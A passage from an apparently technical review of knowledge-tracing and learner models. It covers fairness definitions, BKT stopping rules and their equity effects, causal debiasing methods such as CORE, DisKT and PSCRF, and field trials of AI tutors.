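Collecting more labels for sensitive attributes creates other problems. Yu and colleagues note that these attributes may be unavailable or ethically problematic to collect, and the FairLISA paper acknowledges that even a partial set could leak in storage or transfer. A school also needs legal permission to process them. But without any labels, nobody can check whether a remedy has worked for the students it was meant to help.

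### Fairness as a logical rule

A neural-symbolic model already accepts written rules about teaching, so a developer might add rules about fairness. In Responsible-DKT's notation, a rule for the reading example could look like this:

correct(t, x) ← not_mastered(x, t), weaker_reader

The rule would have its own weight, so three wrong answers could count less against a weaker reader than against other students. But training sets the weights to predict answers, and this rule adds no requirement to treat the groups fairly. It also needs a reading label for every student.

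A fairness requirement usually concerns whole groups, for example that the model should predict success equally often for both. No single student's computation graph in Responsible-DKT can show whether such a statement is true. The developer would have to check it across many students at once and add a penalty to the training loss, such as:

λ × |average prediction for group c − average prediction for group b|

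Developers can use a penalty like this without writing it as a logical rule. *Fair Prediction of Students' Summative Performance Changes Using Online Learning Behavior Data* adds one to models that predict changes in the results of 14,252 online learners. The penalty is based on treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. A teacher could read and challenge the requirement more easily if it were written as a rule, but the model would still minimise the same quantity.

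There is little evidence on whether fairness rules work in learner models. The published tests of Responsible-DKT cover only teaching rules, and the fairness methods in Yu and colleagues' survey use causal adjustment, changes to the training objective or retraining rather than logical rules. Even with the teaching rules in place, more than a third of Responsible-DKT's updates still went the wrong way. A weighted fairness rule could fail in the same way, so a developer would still have to measure the gap after training.

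Whoever writes the rule also has to choose a definition of fairness. For example, a rule requiring equal predicted success across groups would cause errors on Eedi, where the groups' real success rates differ.

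## Do fair predictions lead to fair teaching?

A tutor can predict two groups' answers equally well and still end one group's practice too early. The audits described earlier compare predictions, not the decisions a tutor bases on them.

### One stopping rule, two students

Suppose two students start without a skill. One has a 0.30 probability of learning it from each task, and the other a 0.05 probability. If t is this learning rate, the probability that a student has the skill after n tasks is:

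1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

The faster student's chance of having the skill passes 95% after 9 tasks, and the slower student's after 59. A tutor that assumes a learning rate of 0.15 for both would stop them after 19 tasks. The faster student would then have done ten tasks too many, and the slower one would have only a 62% chance of having the skill.

This calculation ignores the students' answers. A tutor that uses BKT lowers its estimate after most mistakes, so it would give the slower student more practice. Doroudi and Brunskill used simulations to measure how much of the problem remains.

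### When the model is wrong about learning

They began with simulated students who learn exactly as BKT assumes. Each student had one of the same two learning rates, no prior knowledge, and guess and slip rates of 0.2. Fitting one BKT model to a mixed group gave a shared learning rate of 0.096. They then taught 5,000 students of each kind, using several rules for when to end practice. Extra exercises are those a student did after learning the skill.

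| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who left without the skill | Fast learners who left without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BKT model, 0.95 threshold | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

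The shared model was much fairer than a fixed amount of practice, which would have needed about 46 extra exercises per student to make the gap as small. But slow learners were still about 18 times as likely as fast learners to leave without the skill. With a 0.95 threshold, about 5% of students are expected to leave without it, and under the shared model nearly all of them were slow learners.

A stricter rule narrows the gap but requires more practice from every student, and it may not be enough. Doroudi and Brunskill cite a finding from Khan Academy, which at one point required ten correct answers in a row. Students who had needed more problems to reach ten in a row were more likely to get the next problem wrong.

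The second simulation gave BKT students who do not learn in the way it assumes. They followed the additive factor model (AFM), in which the chance of a right answer rises a little with every exercise:

P(right answer on exercise i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

θ is the student's starting level and γ is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.10 for fast ones. The table shows a student's probability of answering the next exercise correctly when the tutor declared mastery.

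| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Shared BKT model | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| BKT model fitted to each group | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AFM, 0.95 threshold | 0.955 | 0.962 |

Fitting BKT separately to each group left the gap at 0.11 and made the result slightly worse for both groups. BKT cannot represent a half-learned skill, so it fitted the gradual improvement with slip rates above 0.4. A student who gets barely half the exercises right then looks like one who has the skill but often slips.

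The AFM-based tutor brought both groups to the same level. Among the BKT-type students, it left at most 0.2% of either group without the skill, but it gave slow learners 19 extra exercises and fast learners 10.

In their 1994 study, Corbett and Anderson saw a similar pattern in real students. Below-average students did more exercises than the others but still fewer than they needed, and they scored worse on the test than the model predicted. Adjusting the parameters to each student's error rate improved the predictions. In later experiments, however, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model rated nearly everyone as having mastered the material. Doroudi and Brunskill's second simulation may explain this.

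### The most knowledge in the least time

For Doroudi and Brunskill, teaching is equitable when different groups reach the same level of knowledge, even if one group takes longer. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, make time part of the definition. They consider a tutoring policy, meaning a rule that chooses each exercise and decides when to stop. If there are K skills to teach, a policy π is equitable for a student when:

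L(π) = K, and T(π) is the smallest T of any policy that also teaches all K

L is the number of skills the student can be expected to master, and T is the expected number of exercises. A system is equitable if this holds for every student. No real tutor can meet this standard, because it would have to know from the first exercise how each student learns.

Their model, Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing (B²KT), approximates it by estimating how a student learns along with what the student knows. It starts with several possible types of student, each with its own BKT parameters, and revises the probability of each type after every answer. Estimated mastery is an average across the types:

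P(mastered | answers) = Σ P(mastered | type, answers) × P(type | answers)

If the slow and fast types from the first simulation each start with a probability of 0.5, the first answer doesn't change those probabilities, because no student has the skill yet. By the second exercise, a slow student has a 0.05 chance of having the skill and a fast one 0.30, so their chances of a right answer are 0.23 and 0.38. A right answer raises the probability that the student is fast to 0.38/0.61, or 0.62. After the usual learning step, the mastery estimate would be 0.22 under the slow model and 0.74 under the fast one, and B²KT's weighted average is 0.54.

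B²KT assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate, so what it infers from one skill carries over to the next. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested it on 400 simulated students. These are the results for a course of 20 skills:

| Model | Slow: skills learned | Slow: exercises | Fast: skills learned | Fast: exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BKT | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Correct BKT model for each group | 97.6% | 493 | 97.2% | 121 |
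| B²KT | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

Without information on which learners were slow or fast, B²KT came close to the correct models, and the five-point gap between the groups disappeared. More than half of that change came from fast learners mastering less, although they also did 50 fewer exercises each. Slow learners mastered about two points more and did 26 more exercises.

Under the paper's rule for comparing policies, one policy is more equitable than another only if both teach the same number of skills and no student takes longer under the first. B²KT is not more equitable than the shared model by this rule. The argument for B²KT instead uses Doroudi and Brunskill's measure, the gap between groups.

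The advantage also takes time to appear. With only one skill to teach, B²KT was as uneven as the shared model, and 94.5% of slow learners mastered the skill, compared with all fast learners. B²KT also has difficulty with students who don't match any of its types. When students had a learning rate of 0.18, which was not among those types, the share of skills learned fell from 98.8% in a one-skill course to 94.2% in a 20-skill course. As such a student answers more questions, the model probably gives more weight to one of its existing types, most likely the fast one.

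The simulated students all learned according to BKT's assumptions, so the experiments don't show whether B²KT would avoid the problem in Doroudi and Brunskill's second simulation.

### Equal AUC, unequal teaching

Tschiatschek and colleagues also constructed a model that looks fair in an audit but leads to very unequal teaching. Students in group 1 learn a skill with probability 0.1 per exercise and guess correctly with probability 0.4. For group 2, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. A tutor with the correct model for each group teaches both groups about 96% of 20 skills, but its predictions have an AUC of 0.739 for group 1 and 0.671 for group 2, a gap that an auditor might call unfair.

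The alternative is a single BKT model with a learning rate of 0.65, a slip rate of 0.4 and a guess rate of 0.1. Its AUC is 0.672 for group 1 and 0.673 for group 2, so it would easily pass the audit. With this model controlling when practice ends, group 1 learns 29% of the skills and group 2 learns 75%.

The cause is the learning rate the model assumes. At a rate of 0.65, it predicts that 96% of students will have a skill after three exercises, before it takes any answers into account. Both groups therefore get about three exercises per skill, which is far too few for either, especially the group that learns more slowly. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only ranking.

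The example is artificial and does not show how often such mismatches occur in practice. It does show that equal AUC does not guarantee equal teaching. Equal time does not guarantee it either, since the two groups did almost the same number of exercises (61 and 64).

DKT failed differently in the same study. A tutor that used DKT to choose the skill that would most raise predicted success taught each group only about a tenth of the skills. It kept assigning the same skill, apparently because the network had learned only that students get more answers right over time.

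### Students with short histories

A model needs a student's answers before it can adapt to that student, so its estimates may be least reliable for students who have done little practice. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, addresses this problem. It uses data from 2,678 students on a middle-school mathematics platform where they could chat with a bot after each problem. The students made only about four attempts each.

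A language model scored each chat for signs such as confusion or requests for help, and judged whether the student had mastered the unit. A component called a gate then combined two scores for the next answer, z₁ from past answers and z₂ from the chats:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The model then converts z into a probability. Suppose a student's few answers give a score of −0.4 and the chats give 1.2. With α at 0.5, the predicted chance of a right answer is 0.60. With α at 0.9, which gives past answers much more weight, it falls to 0.44.

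The researchers trained the gate by reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising uneven accuracy across ten groups of students ranked by how much they had practised. The table gives the average AUC across the groups and the AUC of the worst-predicted group.

| Input | DKT: average | DKT: worst group | SAKT: average | SAKT: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.579 | 0.483 |
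| Answers and chats, no gate | 0.592 | 0.544 | 0.575 | 0.516 |
| Answers and chats, with gate | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.603 | 0.567 |

Adding the chats without a gate slightly lowered the average, so they helped overall only when the model could vary how much weight it gave them. The gains are modest, and the paper reports no margins of error. Even with the gate, the AUC is 0.57, which makes the predictions a poor basis for deciding when a student can stop practising.

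The paper also describes its ten groups in two ways, by each student's total practice and by how far each student was through their own history. The first compares different students and the second compares early and late moments for the same students, so it is unclear which kind of unevenness shrank. The researchers did not examine demographic groups or report the weights the gate learned. They have not yet shown that the gate relies more on chats when answers are scarce, as they intended it to.

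### What should a fair tutor equalise?

The definitions above set different goals, and each goal implies a different rule for when practice ends. If fairness means equal time, both students in the opening example stop after 19 tasks, when one almost certainly has the skill and the other has a 62% chance of having it. A school timetable imposes roughly this rule.

If fairness means equal outcomes, each student practises until they reach the same mastery, which takes 9 tasks for one and 59 for the other. A tutor could also equalise outcomes by giving everyone an enormous amount of practice. Doroudi and Brunskill treat the wasted time as a secondary concern. Under Tschiatschek and colleagues' definition, needless practice is itself inequitable, so the faster student must stop after 9 tasks.

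The goals conflict more sharply when time is limited. If each student has time for 59 tasks, the faster student can finish six skills and the slower student only one. Both have progressed as quickly as they can, but the gap in what they know has grown. Preventing that would mean holding the faster student back or giving the slower one more time. Tschiatschek and colleagues' definition avoids the conflict because it sets no deadline. Doroudi and Brunskill say that a proper notion of equity for several skills must consider both how many skills students learn and how well they learn them.

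"Best progress" is also ambiguous under a deadline. The slower student could spread the 59 tasks over six skills, about ten each. That gives a 40% chance of learning each skill, or 2.4 skills on average, compared with 0.95 from spending all 59 tasks on one. A tutor that maximised the number of skills learned would therefore end practice early on every skill. This might suit a vocabulary list, but in algebra the student would reach each new topic without the skills it requires.

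### Do students differ that much in learning speed?

The simulations assume that some students learn six times as fast as others. A 2023 study by Koedinger and others suggests that real differences are much smaller. Across 27 datasets, students at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, and those at the 75th percentile needed about 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, the figures were 8 and 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found similarly small differences in learning rate in larger and more recent samples.

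If that is right, developers should worry less about a shared learning rate and more about a shared prior. But the finding applies to good learning conditions. According to an account from Carnegie Mellon University, the systems in the 2023 study kept students active and gave them immediate feedback.

The estimate also depends on which answers researchers include. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the same model (a version of AFM) using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed. Learning usually slows with practice, so a line fitted to 300 attempts is flatter than one fitted to five, even for the same student.

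Lee and colleagues leave open whether learning speeds really differ widely. They warn against comparing groups' learning rates in fairness audits without checking how much each group practised. If a tutor gives struggling students more exercises, that alone may lower their estimated learning rate.

### What field studies have found

A few randomised trials of working tutors report learning gains by group. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Half the students received problems in a fixed order. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling, and chose the difficulty of the next problem accordingly. Among the 770 students analysed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final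 exam taken without AI help.

Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, compared with 0.008 for experienced students. Students at less selective schools gained 0.173, compared with 0.039 at more selective schools. Adaptive teaching may therefore help students who start behind, but direct tests of these differences gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.066 for experience and 0.328 for school type. The analysis also left out 154 final-year students for whom the algorithm started late. Including them reduced the overall gain to about 0.11, which was no longer statistically significant.

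In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues tested a tutor that chose between hints, prompts and encouragement for children learning about volume. Neither of their two studies found a significant average gain over the control group. In both, children with the lowest pretest scores benefited most, but the second study analysed only 35 children. The tutor also included a story that the control version lacked, so the adaptive support may not have caused the benefit.

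*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared four weeks of science revision on Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils' usual revision in English secondary schools, and examined whether disadvantaged pupils benefited as much as others. Pupils eligible for the pupil premium gained 0.28 standard deviations and others gained 0.35. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.57 marks on a 35-mark test, with a 95% interval from −2.25 to 3.39. Since the average gain was 2.56 marks, this interval is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The final test was also missed by 30.7% of the pupils.

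None of these trials varied the rule for ending practice. In Taipei, both groups completed about the same number of problems, and Medly's pupils had one set activity a week. A direct test would randomly assign students to different stopping rules, then examine every group on the skills the tutor had marked as mastered.

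## What does causal structure add to a learner model?

Causal structure is a set of explicit assumptions about what affects what. Researchers add it to a learner model in the hope of separating real effects from patterns created by how questions and hints were chosen. A randomised trial can show what a teaching rule does to students, but developers fit most learner models to logs of ordinary lessons. In those logs, the questions and hints a student received often depended on how well the student was doing.

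They use the word "causal" for at least five different things:

| What researchers call causal | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Links from learning theory built into a network | Does the model rely on factors that experts consider relevant? |
| Counterfactual removal of bias | How much of a prediction comes from the student's history, and how much from the question? |
| Fairness along chosen paths | Which influences of family background should count? |
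| Discovery of prerequisites | Does learning one skill help students learn another? |
| Effect of a teaching action | Would a student learn more with a hint than without one? |

Claims about prerequisites and teaching actions describe students, while the other three uses mostly describe how a model reaches its predictions. A model can follow its causal graph perfectly even if the graph is wrong about students.

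### Causal graphs and confounding

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, with no loops. A small one for tutoring could have three arrows:

- preparation → hint, because weaker students ask for more hints
- preparation → next answer, because better-prepared students get more answers right
- hint → next answer, which is the effect the developer wants to measure

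Preparation is a confounder, meaning it affects both whether a student gets a hint and whether the student answers correctly. Suppose 100 students are well prepared and 100 are not, and a hint raises every student's chance of a right answer by 0.10.

| | Students who took the hint | Their chance of a right answer | Students who did not | Their chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 20 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 |
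| Poorly prepared | 80 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 |

Overall, 58% of the students who took the hint answer correctly, compared with 72% of the others. A developer who looked only at these totals would conclude that hints do harm.

Researchers write do(hint) for giving everyone the hint regardless of preparation, which removes the arrow from preparation to hint. If preparation is the only confounder, they can calculate the result from the logs:

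P(right | do(hint)) = Σ P(right | hint, preparation) × P(preparation)

The sum is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. The same calculation without the hint gives 0.60, so the hint's true effect is 0.10. *Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation* (2025), a study of recommender systems, gives the back-door criterion, the general condition for this adjustment. The confounder must not be an effect of the hint, and it must block every path between hint and answer that contains an arrow into the hint.

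Confounding can also make something look more helpful than it is. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate mastery of concepts, gives problem difficulty as an example. People are less likely to use a concept or answer correctly when a problem is hard, so observational data overstate how much the concept helps.

The adjustment also requires a good measure of the confounder, and a tutor can only estimate how well prepared a student is. Suppose a pretest classifies 80% of each group correctly. Adjusting for the pretest result gives 0.61 with the hint and 0.69 without it, so a helpful hint still looks harmful. Giving out hints at random avoids the problem, because preparation then doesn't affect who gets one.

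### CORE and answer bias

In *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023) use the term "answer bias" for the imbalance described earlier, in which most questions get mostly right or mostly wrong answers. They built a predictor that ignored the student and chose the more common result for each question. They also tested DKT, DKVMN and AKT on the original test data and on a version resampled so that each question had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

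The table gives AUC. The averages for the original test are calculated from the balanced results and the reported drops.

| Dataset | Question alone, original test | Average of three models, original test | Average of three models, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.684 | 0.756 | 0.661 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.678 | 0.755 | 0.665 |
| EdNet | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.552 |

On EdNet, a dataset from the tutoring service Santa, using a student's history improved AUC by less than 0.01. Average accuracy fell by 10 to 17 percentage points on the balanced tests. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models succeed largely by memorising which answer is more common.

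The drop alone does not prove that the models are flawed. Suppose half of a class has a 0.95 chance of answering an easy question correctly and the other half has a 0.85 chance. A model that has these exact probabilities will predict success for everyone and be right 90% of the time. On a balanced test it will be right only 50% of the time, because the resampling has reduced the share of correct answers to half. Difficulty does affect answers, and the balanced test measures how well a model predicts without it.

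Cui and colleagues' method, CORE, starts from a causal graph with three paths to an answer. The student and the question together determine the relevant knowledge, which affects the answer. The student also affects the answer directly, for example by guessing. The question has a direct effect too, and Cui and colleagues attribute answer bias to it.

CORE trains a separate network branch for each route and then makes two predictions. One uses all three branches. The other is counterfactual and uses only the question, with a learned constant in place of the other two branches. In causal terms, CORE subtracts the question's direct effect from the total effect:

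total effect − direct effect = prediction from everything − prediction from the question alone

If the model predicts 0.80 with a student's history and 0.70 from the question alone, the history adds 0.10. Cui and colleagues use the same idea but subtract the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives 0.13 here.

This difference is no longer a probability of success. A student with predictions of 0.95 and 0.94 would score lower than one with predictions of 0.40 and 0.30, despite being far more likely to answer correctly. CORE also subtracts the same amount for every student on a given question, so the subtraction can change how the model compares answers to different questions, but not which student it ranks higher on any one question.

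On the balanced tests, CORE raised AUC by an average of 0.053 for DKT, 0.015 for DKVMN and 0.009 for AKT. Only part of the gain came from the subtraction. In an ablation, adding the extra branches to DKT without subtracting anything produced about half of the improvement on ASSISTments 2017 and EdNet and nearly three-quarters on ASSISTments 2009.

### DisKT and a student's past success

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias*, focus on the student's record instead of the question. They found that deep knowledge tracing (DKT) often kept predicting success on easy skills for students who had answered wrongly, and failure on hard skills for students who had answered correctly. A tutor using such predictions could give struggling students work that is too hard and strong students work that is too easy.

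In their causal graph, a student's past success rate on each skill is a confounder, because it influences both the model's representation of the student and its prediction. Their model, DisKT, tries to remove this influence in four steps:

1. It separates a student's right answers from the wrong ones. It treats the right answers as signs of easy, familiar skills and the wrong ones as signs of difficult, unfamiliar skills.
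2. It forms one representation from the whole history (H), one from the right answers (H⁺) and one from the wrong answers (H⁻). In H⁺ and H⁻, it reduces the influence of answers that look like guesses or slips, such as a right answer on a very hard skill.
3. It subtracts the two partial representations from the full one: X = H − (H⁺ + H⁻).
4. It predicts the next answer from X, the question and the difference between H⁺ and H⁻.

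The separation is crude because DisKT classes right answers as "easy", even when a student has solved a hard problem by understanding it. Zhou and colleagues describe DisKT as an "approximate causal model".

It nevertheless had the highest AUC of 17 models on all 11 datasets they tried. Its average relative improvement over the best competitor was 3.2%. These four results cover most of the range:

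| Dataset | Best competitor | DisKT |
|---|---|---|
| Statics course | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| EdNet | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Database course | 0.837 | 0.877 |

Zhou and colleagues also divided EdNet by the share of right answers, then trained models on one part and tested them on another. Some competitors fell to an AUC of about 0.5, while DisKT stayed above 0.6. Removing the subtraction hurt DisKT's performance badly on data with at least 80% right answers but only slightly on data with fewer than 60%, so the subtraction seems to help most where the share of right answers is high.

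The graph is harder to defend as a description of students, because it has an arrow from a student's past success rates to their sequence of right and wrong answers. A success rate is calculated from answers, so it cannot have caused them. The arrow makes more sense as a description of how a neural network builds its representation of a student.

### Can answer logs show which graph is right?

CORE treats the question's direct effect on the answer as the source of bias, whereas DisKT leaves this effect out of its analysis on the grounds that it is relevant only in extreme cases, such as famous unsolved mathematical problems.

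Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge States with Ability and Proficiency Modeling for Knowledge Tracing*, propose a different cause. They argue that models confuse early learning with later practice, and that separating right answers from wrong ones is too coarse to fix this. Their model, PAKT, splits a student's answers on each skill at the point where the student reaches a set number of right ones. Across six datasets, it improved AUC by an average of 0.82%.

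All three methods improved prediction on their chosen tests, so better prediction can't show which graph is correct. Each method also changed the network in ways that could improve prediction for reasons unrelated to causal structure.

Logs have a further gap, because they contain no answers to questions that students skipped or never received. If students skip what they find hard, a model trained on the remaining answers may misjudge what they know. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing*, try to correct this by estimating the model's error on every question, answered or not:

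estimated error = ê + (o / p)(e − ê)

Here ê is a guess at the error, and e is the actual error, which researchers can calculate only if the student answered. The estimated probability that the student answers is p, and o is 1 if the student answered and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ê is 0.5, e is 0.8 and a quarter of similar students answer the question. The formula gives 1.7 for those who answer and 0.5 for those who don't, so the average is 0.80, which is correct. If the developer wrongly set p at 0.5, the average would be 0.65.

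The estimate is correct on average if either p or ê is accurate, a property called double robustness. Large corrections such as 1.7 also make training unstable, so Zhan and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the model's internal state from changing too abruptly. They report better predictions for several models on nine datasets.

However, ordinary logs can't confirm that either condition holds. Nobody knows how a student would have answered a skipped question, and students may skip for reasons the model doesn't record. Tiredness, for instance, could make a student both more likely to skip a question and more likely to get it wrong. To check the correction, a platform could ask a random sample of students to answer questions they can normally skip.

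### PSCRF and the influence of family background

Zhang and colleagues apply causal graphs to fairness between social groups. Their path-specific method, PSCRF, is based on the view that family background influences a student's estimated proficiency in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. A model should not infer that students know less because they are poor, but it may consider whether they have books or a computer for schoolwork.

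PSCRF therefore learns two representations of each student. One captures the sensitive attribute, such as an index of the family's economic, social and cultural status, and the path through it to proficiency is the shortcut. The other captures useful information about the student and the home, and its path stays open. To block the shortcut, PSCRF estimates what the model would conclude about an average student with this student's family background, and subtracts it:

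fair proficiency = σ(θ − βθ*)

θ is the ordinary estimate, θ* is the estimate for the average student, and β is the strength of the correction, which the model learns during training. A penalty also pushes the average predictions for disadvantaged, middle and advantaged students closer together.

The researchers tested PSCRF on answers from 8,485 Australian and 5,777 Brazilian students in the PISA assessment. The table gives the Australian results for a model based on item response theory. The fairness gap is the standard deviation of the three groups' true-positive rates.

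| Version | Fairness gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.034 | 0.798 |
| Original model with family status as an input | 0.060 | 0.808 |
| Ordinary fairness penalty, no causal graph | 0.011 | 0.796 |
| Full PSCRF | 0.005 | 0.802 |
| PSCRF without its group penalty | 0.061 | 0.809 |

PSCRF had the smallest gap and a slightly higher AUC than the original model. But without the group penalty, it was less fair than the original and no fairer than a model that openly used family status. The causal subtraction did not reduce unfairness by itself, and an ordinary penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

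The smaller gap also came at a cost in accuracy that AUC does not reveal. Zhang and colleagues report how often students in each wealth group answered correctly and how often KaNCD, a neural diagnosis model, predicted that they would:

| | Poor | Average | Wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of right answers | 0.474 | 0.545 | 0.643 |
| KaNCD | 0.478 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| KaNCD with PSCRF | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.627 |

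The untreated model predicted poorer students' performance almost exactly, but PSCRF made it overestimate them by more than five points. In a tutor, this could end their practice too early. The untreated model underestimated Brazilian students, predicting 30% correct answers when they achieved 39%, and PSCRF left that prediction unchanged.

The choice of useful information is also questionable. The researchers selected the five home characteristics that correlated most strongly with family status: books, tablet computers, an internet connection, a computer for schoolwork and e-book readers. They argue that these contribute directly to students' abilities, but they measured only the correlation with family status. When they repeated the procedure for fathers' education, it picked works of art in the home. A model that uses characteristics chosen because they track family status can still rely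 on family status as a shortcut.

Even a correct causal graph would not determine which of its paths are fair. An experiment could establish whether giving pupils tablets improves their mathematics, but whether a tutor should then expect less of a child without one is an ethical question. Yu and colleagues list CORE, DisKT and PSCRF together as fairness methods, but CORE and DisKT correct for question difficulty and past success and do not compare social groups.

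### Finding prerequisites in answer data

A tutor can use prerequisite relations between skills to teach them in the right order. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews several models that infer such relations from student data. According to *ProPRL* (2026), most existing methods rely mainly on how close two concepts are in a network's internal representation. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which concept comes first.

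Hong, Karbasi and Pottie (2025), in *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, looked for direction in the predictions of DKT. They simulated a student who answered exercise i correctly up to 100 times or more, until the predictions settled, and then calculated an influence score for every other exercise j:

influence of i on j = P(j right after i) / sum of P(k right after i) over all exercises k

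They drew an arrow wherever the score passed a threshold, and set the threshold just high enough to remove every loop. They interpret the resulting graph as causal. To test it, they retrained DKT on only the exercises in the graph, and separately on random selections of the same number of exercises. AUC was higher with the graph's exercises on all three ASSISTments datasets (0.875 vs. 0.851, 0.758 vs. 0.721, and 0.712 vs. 0.703).

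Some of the arrows look sensible, such as those from the first pie-chart exercise to the later ones. But a graph without loops isn't necessarily causal, and a high enough threshold will remove the loops from any set of scores. Suppose two skills influence each other almost equally, with scores of 0.014 and 0.012. The threshold for the 2009 data was 0.0129, so only one arrow would remain, and the tiny difference would make it look as if one skill should be taught before the other.

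The score is also higher for easy exercises, because students are likely to get them right whichever exercise came before. After repeated success on adding and subtracting decimals, the three highest predictions were for ordering integers, multiplying and dividing integers, and adding whole numbers. If a high score meant that the first skill was a prerequisite for the second, students should learn to add decimals before whole numbers, the reverse of the usual order.

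Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some arrows may reflect indirect correlations. They also note that the selected exercises may differ from the random ones in difficulty, topic or the students who attempted them, any of which could explain the higher AUC. A direct test would be to randomly assign students to learn the two skills in one order or the other, then compare how much practice each group needed.

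### Is a rule that teachers endorse causal?

Experts can also supply the links. *Towards responsible AI for education* and later papers by the same group present this as a way to give a network causal knowledge. In *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge*, the study of the AutoThinking game, the researchers gave high starting weights to the links their rules specified and near-zero starting weights to the rest.

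After training, the network's unit for programming concepts gave a weight of 3.0 to loops and conditionals and only about 0.25 to small cheese. The researchers take this as a sign that the model follows the causal relationships they introduced. But the starting weights already favoured those links, so the final weights don't independently confirm them.

The data give little support either. In the training set, use of functions correlated with the final score at only 0.01 and debugging at 0.07. Confounding could be hiding an effect, as it hid the benefit of the hint, but the case for calling these links causal rests on the experts' judgement.

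The links may also point the wrong way. Under the rules, players' skills depend on how much they use debugging, simulation and functions. It is at least as plausible that players use these tools because they are skilled. A model can use such behaviour as evidence of skill, but making unskilled players click the debugging button would not necessarily teach them anything.

The mastery rule in Responsible-DKT, which responds to two right answers in a row, has the same limit. If a tutor displayed the solutions and a student copied them, the rule would still apply, although the student might have learned nothing. The rule is reasonable for assessment because right answers usually indicate knowledge, but a tutoring action that leads to right answers does not necessarily lead to knowledge.

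Hooshyar and colleagues are right that a neural-symbolic model can include causal dependencies, provided that someone has good grounds for them. Teachers' knowledge is a legitimate source of such grounds, because every causal analysis needs assumptions from outside the data. For instance, a teacher who knows that weaker students ask for more hints may identify a confounder that the developer missed. Agreement among teachers makes an assumption more credible, but if an experiment contradicts the assumption, the developer should change the rule based on it.

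### Measuring the effect of a teaching action

Even BKT's learning rate is a causal claim about practice, but developers fit it to logs of students who may also have had lessons or done homework between exercises. The rate can therefore include learning that the tutor did not cause.

Learning platforms can separate the two by assigning teaching actions at random. *E-TRIALS* (2025) describes experiments inside ASSISTments. One compares worked examples that closely resemble the current problem with examples that differ from it. In another, some students are asked to write down what they understand and what confuses them before they request another hint, while the others receive hints as usual.

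*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a large immediate effect in a trial on Eedi with 165 students in British classrooms, 91 assigned to fixed hints and 74 to interactive tutoring. Students with fixed hints corrected their mistakes 64.5% of the time, compared with more than 90% for those with a tutor. LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching, had an estimated benefit of 27.7 percentage points (interval 24.6 to 30.4). Fixed hints did better at resolving misconceptions than at correcting mistakes, with a success rate of 86.4% on the study's measure, which left less room for tutoring to improve on them.

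These are average effects, whereas a learner model has to help choose an action for one student. A developer would need to estimate the effect separately at different levels of mastery, because a hint that helps a beginner may waste the time of a student who has nearly mastered the skill. This takes far more data than estimating the average.

The developer also has to decide which outcome matters. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) estimates the effects of different kinds of help on 1,336 biology questions, compared with no help. Help raised success on the next attempt at the same question by an average of 6.1%, but success across the whole practice session by only 0.6%. A tutor that chose hints by their effect on the next attempt could favour those that give the answer away.

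## Can a trained learner model reveal or forget a student's data?

Measuring what helps one student requires detailed records of many others, and a model trained on those records can keep traces of them. An outsider may be able to tell whose records went into the model. If a student wants their own records removed, the developer has to change the trained model as well as delete the files.

### How a model gives away its training data

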